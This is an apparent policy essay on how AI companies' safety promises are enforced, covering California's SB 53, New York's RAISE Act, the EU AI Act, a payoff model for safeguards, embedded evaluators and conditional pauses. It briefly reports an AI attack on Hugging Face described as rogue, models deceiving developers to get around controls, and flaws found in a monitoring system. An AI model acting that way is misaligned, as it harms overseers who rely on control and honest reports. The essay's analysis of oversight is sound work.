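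The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky conduct. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California can also seek up to $2,500 per violation, and a misleading statement made to many customers can count as many violations. Bonta's other main claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers harm to a community's health or safety. This claim does not depend on a promise, so OpenAI could not avoid it by making fewer promises.

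### Publish a framework and follow it

SB 53, California's statute for frontier developers, does not appear on the complaint's title page. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

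Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and oversees its own use of its models. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework. It must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and it must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers.

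SB 53 does not specify how dangerous a model must be before safeguards apply, or how strong those safeguards must be. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says that companies choose their own rules and only have to follow them. A company can also change its rules if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law thus ends silent revisions like OpenAI's omission of its promise to assist a rival, at least for promises in the legal framework, but it does not stop a company from weakening those promises.

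Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which apply if a company fails to publish, makes false statements about risk or departs from its own framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). He does not have to prove that anyone was harmed, but he needs evidence of what happened inside the company. Outsiders can do little to help him because the law exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

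The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. A firm that would lose more than $1 million by delaying a launch could save money by launching on time and paying the fine, unless the state found many violations or the publicity hurt its business.

SB 53's reporting rule did not cover the best-known incident of the law's first year. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a materially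 higher risk of catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the stricter one.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 soon after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developer did not intend. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

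OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both read the text and found no ambiguity. Even if OpenAI described its intention accurately, its reading allows it to keep releasing models without the safeguards for as long as it has no reliable test of whether they can work on their own over long periods.

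In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirements. In it, the company says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview or full version of GPT-5.6, or for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident that it complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no loss-of-control category.

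The September allegation is stronger than the one about Codex because it needs less interpretation. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, SB 53 appears to require it to publish a summary of the assessments behind them, and if it did not assign them, it did not follow its framework. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its published tests cover the same dangers under different headings, but this is hard to argue for loss of control if neither the tests nor the older framework addressed it. The public record of Bonta's suit shows no ruling on either allegation. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they cover conduct during testing and let a judge order changes, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for capped fines.

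Legislators in Illinois have followed California with SB 315, and those in New York with the RAISE Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's, it requires developers to publish frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office could matter more than the higher fines, since a regulator with permanent staff can question a company before anything goes wrong, while California relies on its attorney general to sue.

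### Duties set by the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2025, its rules for general-purpose models have required developers to document new models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

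Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties apply even if the developer has never published a safety promise.

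Words such as "reduce" are still vague, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice with the industry's help. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

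In that chapter, signatories promise to set risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic therefore kept a promise in Europe that resembles the pause commitment it dropped from its own policy. The company still makes the first judgment about what is acceptable, which is a large gap, but it has to explain that judgment to a regulator that can disagree.

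The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

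Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use these powers. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against Musk's social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. AI companies could release several generations of models in that time. An early request for documents, or an order to delay a release, would therefore be better evidence of enforcement than a fine.

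| Law | Trigger | Enforcer | What it must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 (deception) | A misleading claim, omission or practice | FTC | That it was material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Usually a binding order; heavy fines for breaking the order |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a framework, report an incident or tell the truth about risk | State attorney general | That the company's conduct departed from the law or its own text | Up to $1 million per violation |
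| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar failures, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Failing in a duty set by the Act | European Commission | That the company did not meet the duty, whatever it had promised | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

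### Federal pressure on state laws

President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Gallagher notes that on 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override these laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

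The FTC's July proposal adds a less direct threat. It treats an AI company as deceptive if it steers its models' answers towards undisclosed goals that users would not expect. Inside Privacy points out that this could include changes a company makes to comply with a state law. This is a bigger problem for state laws about biased answers than for SB 53, which requires companies to publish documents and does not regulate what models say. Neither an executive order nor an agency's policy statement can repeal SB 53, so Congress would have to pass a law overriding it or a court would have to strike it down.

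The administration has meanwhile become stricter with the companies. In October Trump's AI task force, which Ferguson co-chairs, told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. It is unclear which law would let the task force punish a company that failed to report one. Trump has said the Justice Department and other agencies can rein in companies under existing law. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would again decide how much to publish, and the FTC would lose some of the most specific statements it could hold companies to.

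### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

A company that faces penalties for breaking a promise can avoid them by making a weaker one. In 2024, Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days. If that deadline had been in a framework required by SB 53, the company could have been fined up to $1 million. A cautious lawyer would have told it to promise tests "at regular intervals" instead, and perhaps not to disclose the delay voluntarily.

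Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits this objection well. The company had endorsed the bill, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which SB 53 does not require Anthropic to follow.

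This is good evidence that a company will put less into a document when a government can enforce it, but weaker evidence that enforcement made Anthropic promise less overall. The voluntary policy stayed in force beside the legal one, and the reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment two months later concerned competitors and technical limits, not liability under SB 53. Keeping the two documents separate made that change easier, because Anthropic did not have to amend its legal framework. Still, Anthropic is now legally required to keep a few modest safety promises, whereas before 2026 no law written for AI developers required it to keep any.

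The voluntary policy is also partly subject to law. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the FTC can examine any claim that reaches customers. If Anthropic said it was maintaining a safeguard that it had quietly dropped, it could be in legal trouble whichever document contained the claim.

OpenAI's case gives the objection less support. Its legal framework covers loss of control, which the Midas Project says its voluntary one leaves out, and the legal framework's four risk categories are the same four that signatories to the EU's Code must assess. A list written by outsiders seems to have widened what the company promised. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen that law, which it had opposed. This was a request for more legal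 duties, even if OpenAI made it to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face attack a month earlier or to see its rivals face the same costs.

Deleting promises under legal pressure may also do little harm. Williams and Freund's argument for openly dropping the pause commitment applies here too. If the threat of a fine leads a company to delete only the promises it never meant to keep, customers and regulators get a more accurate picture of its intentions. But a lawyer will also remove promises the company would have kept nine times out of ten, and critics will lose a standard they could have quoted.

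The better reply is for the law to specify what a framework must contain, so that a company cannot avoid a duty by leaving it out. SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover but not the safeguards it must include. An amendment could require frameworks to name the protections that apply at every risk tier, which would make a framework like the one Gallagher describes unlawful. The law could also set a numerical limit, as Britain's did with the 14-day limit.

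Fixed numbers are riskier in a field where tests become obsolete within months. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of detail may be a strength because legislators cannot define the best standards for technology that changes so fast. She proposes borrowing from accounting. In the United States, a specialist private body writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's oversight, which keeps companies from writing their own rules without requiring Congress to write them.

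An equivalent body for AI would need to set both the danger thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. Otherwise a company could promise strong safeguards for its highest tier and define that tier so that no model reached it. But much of the expertise needed to set those thresholds is inside the companies that the body would regulate.

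## Outside inspection and promises that depend on rivals

Someone outside the company must check whether it respects the safety thresholds, whoever sets them. Rivals need to know too, because a company that is alone in keeping a burdensome safeguard may lose ground to one that skips it. Anthropic cited this risk when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Two companies and a safeguard

Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep a safeguard or skip it. If both keep it, each gets 3. If both skip it, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage and both are more likely to have an accident. If only one skips it, that company gets 4 and the other gets 1. The table shows one company's payoffs. The last row adds a penalty f for skipping the safeguard while the rival keeps it, which applies if an outside body detects the skipping, with probability q.

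| | Rival keeps | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Company skips, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Company skips, with penalty | 4 − qf | 2 |

Without the penalty, a company earns one more point by skipping, whatever its rival does. So both skip and get 2 points each, although both would prefer 3.

With the penalty, a company that skips safeguards alone gets less than 3 on average once qf exceeds 1. If the outside body catches a quarter of breaches, the penalty must exceed 4. Companies that compete for years can also punish a breach by skipping safeguards in return, but they too must first notice it.

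The penalty doesn't help if both companies are already skipping the safeguard. A company that restored it alone would drop from 2 to 1, so mutual skipping remains stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If p is the chance that the rival will keep the safeguard, keeping it is the better choice when p is greater than 1/(qf). With a penalty of 8 and a detection rate of 0.25, a company needs to think its rival is more likely than not to keep the safeguard. If the detection rate doubles to 0.5, any chance above one in four is enough. Better inspection therefore makes cheating less attractive and lets a company keep its safeguard with less trust in its rival.

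A law that penalised a company for skipping the safeguard, regardless of what its rival did, would go further. Once qf exceeded 1, each company would do better to keep the safeguard whether or not its rival did, so neither would need assurance about the other.

### What brings a breach to light

Third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a developer's models or check its safety practices, need both access and a right to publish. An evaluator with full access but no right to publish may help the company fix its mistakes, but rivals and regulators won't learn what it found.

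Access also has to begin early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot judge by testing a model from outside. Apollo, a safety research organisation, was seeking embedded evaluation work when it made this argument, but the attack supports its case.

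An evaluator who depends on the company may see a breach and not report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a 2013 experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and checked some of their readings. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluators would be harder to check this way because a second team cannot simply measure whether a safeguard is adequate.

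Employees may notice breaches that evaluators miss. If an evaluator and an employee each have an independent 25% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one of them does is about 44%, and the penalty in the game needs to exceed only about 2.3 instead of 4. A company can eliminate the employee's chance of exposing a breach by making its staff afraid to speak.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents with his signature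 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The terms could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried out the threat. Much of what the public knows about the rushed GPT-4o tests and the Superalignment team's missing computing power came from people who would speak only anonymously.

California's SB 53 now prohibits large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and requires them to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Other employees rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so someone who reports that the company broke a voluntary promise may have little protection.

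Computer hardware can provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's courage. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres visible in satellite images. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally store a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would check the records on a sample of chips against the training history the company had declared. They would also need a register of who owned the chips. These checks could expose a secret or oversized training run, but not a company that trained openly and skipped its safety tests.

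### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

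Within five weeks, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

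Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic also keeps the six evaluators apart from METR colleagues who work with it on other projects. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but a description of how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

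Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs the company's approval to publish, although Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's publishing rights later. Under Anthropic's stated criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet the company has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Claude.

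Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, so if the team reported no problems, that wouldn't show that there are none. But a small team can still find something important. METR needed the unredacted risk report to work out how close Anthropic was to its own threshold for automated research.

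OpenAI has been slower and given less. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was to allow time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could use. OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research had been more restrictive. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the company received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

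On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

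Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can read the raw reasoning that some models write before answering. OpenAI pays for computing but not for their work. It decides whether to grant requests for more access, and it may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation will receive the complete report.

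Transluce itself says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

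Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for much less. Transluce's terms alone show that he is right about this first phase. But Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI can say that employee-like access is still to come. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI provides that access.

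### Promises that wait for others

Once companies can check on each other, they can make conditional commitments, which bind a company only if named others make or keep the same promise. In the game, each company would promise to keep the safeguard if the other did, so neither would have to risk a payoff of 1.

Amodei's September essay shares its theme with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators unconditionally, but the two steps he proposed next depend on other companies and on governments. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce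 the risk.

The second part, from November, is more specific. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he wants a law requiring a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can help develop its successor without human involvement. Regulators could also block models whose safeguards lagged behind their abilities. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says no security incident prompted the delay.

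Anthropic has in effect split the promise in two, accepting a short wait alone and asking for a longer one that binds everyone. If rivals ignore the short wait, Anthropic loses less than it would by waiting longer. Keeping the short wait may also persuade rivals that Anthropic would keep the longer one, though Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

OpenAI has also become more specific since April, when Altman wrote about collaboration in general terms. On 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each of a series of thresholds, starting with whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI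 cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards.

To compare models, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is exact and takes little compute to measure, but the result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces. Companies would need to use the same hidden test text and the same way of counting. Perplexity can also miss skills that a model gains later through reinforcement learning, including an agent's ability to break into computers. OpenAI proposed using other evaluations alongside it. The company has published its own models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign.

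### When competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a deal to train more slowly or release models later would limit what customers could buy. A good motive may not be a legal defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from competing on price, and the society argued that such competition would lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

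Companies run less antitrust risk when they share details of a security flaw or help write a testing standard. Each can also announce its own limits, because a promise made alone is not an agreement, but "we will wait if you will" sounds like an invitation to make one. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government approve some voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

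The government has a good reason to be involved. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A uniform speed limit could protect the leaders from newer companies as well as protect the public from AI. That doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the limit. Amodei partly accepts this in his own legislative proposal. If a law applied to all developers, they would not need a private agreement, and the careful ones would not have to wait for the others to volunteer.

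### Rivals who stay out, and China

If a company's promise depends on every rival agreeing to do the same, any one of them can block it by refusing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile post about Amodei's plan, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have tested them thoroughly, but a company considering a pause will notice that its rival is still releasing models.

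Governments dealt with this problem in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty could take effect once it was ratified by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption, and it restricted trade in those chemicals with states that stayed out. An AI agreement could similarly begin with the few companies that have the most computing power, and governments could limit the supply of chips or cloud services to the rest. In the game, these limits would penalize a player for skipping even when the rival skipped too.

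China is harder to bring in. Amodei wants cooperation on safety while keeping American export controls on advanced chips. The controls may preserve a lead that gives American companies time to be cautious, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that a joint speed limit is meant to preserve that lead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese labs kept working during the waits he proposes and American labs made no progress, a six-month lead would survive only two or three waits. The lead would shrink more slowly in practice, since his proposal would not stop all development during a wait. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does and doubts that this objection to waiting is very strong.

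The White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it cannot show either government what AI systems the other is training. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for about twenty years.

Counting chips would be a better start, because they are expensive physical objects that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips in declared data centres and look for missing ones. Smuggling would make the count less useful, as would new ways to train a dangerous model with less computing. Each side would also have to let foreigners examine hardware that its military or intelligence services might use, and neither would want to trust recording software that the other had written. No such system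 is in place between the two countries, so a promise that depends on verified Chinese restraint does not currently bind anyone.

### When conditions become excuses

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes has a point about the word "evolving", because OpenAI says the limits may change as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. A developer that judged its own safeguards could decide they had improved whenever it was ready to train a bigger model. But OpenAI also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's old rule for doubtful cases did. If an outside body judged the proof, an evolving limit could still stop a company.

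Promising to act only if rivals do too can be a sincere response to competition and also a convenient reason never to act. One test is whether the company would still refuse if everyone else agreed. Mowshowitz repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether a pause would be desirable "if and only if it included all relevant parties". Saying yes would commit Amodei to supporting a pause once the others had joined. In November he instead called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but also because of AI's benefits and because he thinks developers can build it safely. An agreement with China would remove only the first of these reasons.

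The details of a condition matter too. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify it and has never entered into force because several of them have not. Its condition is clear, but too many states can block it. OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and asked other leading developers to say the same, but it did not say whose agreement would be enough or what it would then have to do. It could promise, for example, that once Anthropic and Google signed the same promise, it would not train beyond a stated perplexity until METR had approved its monitoring. If they signed and OpenAI trained past that point without approval, others could tell that it had broken its promise.
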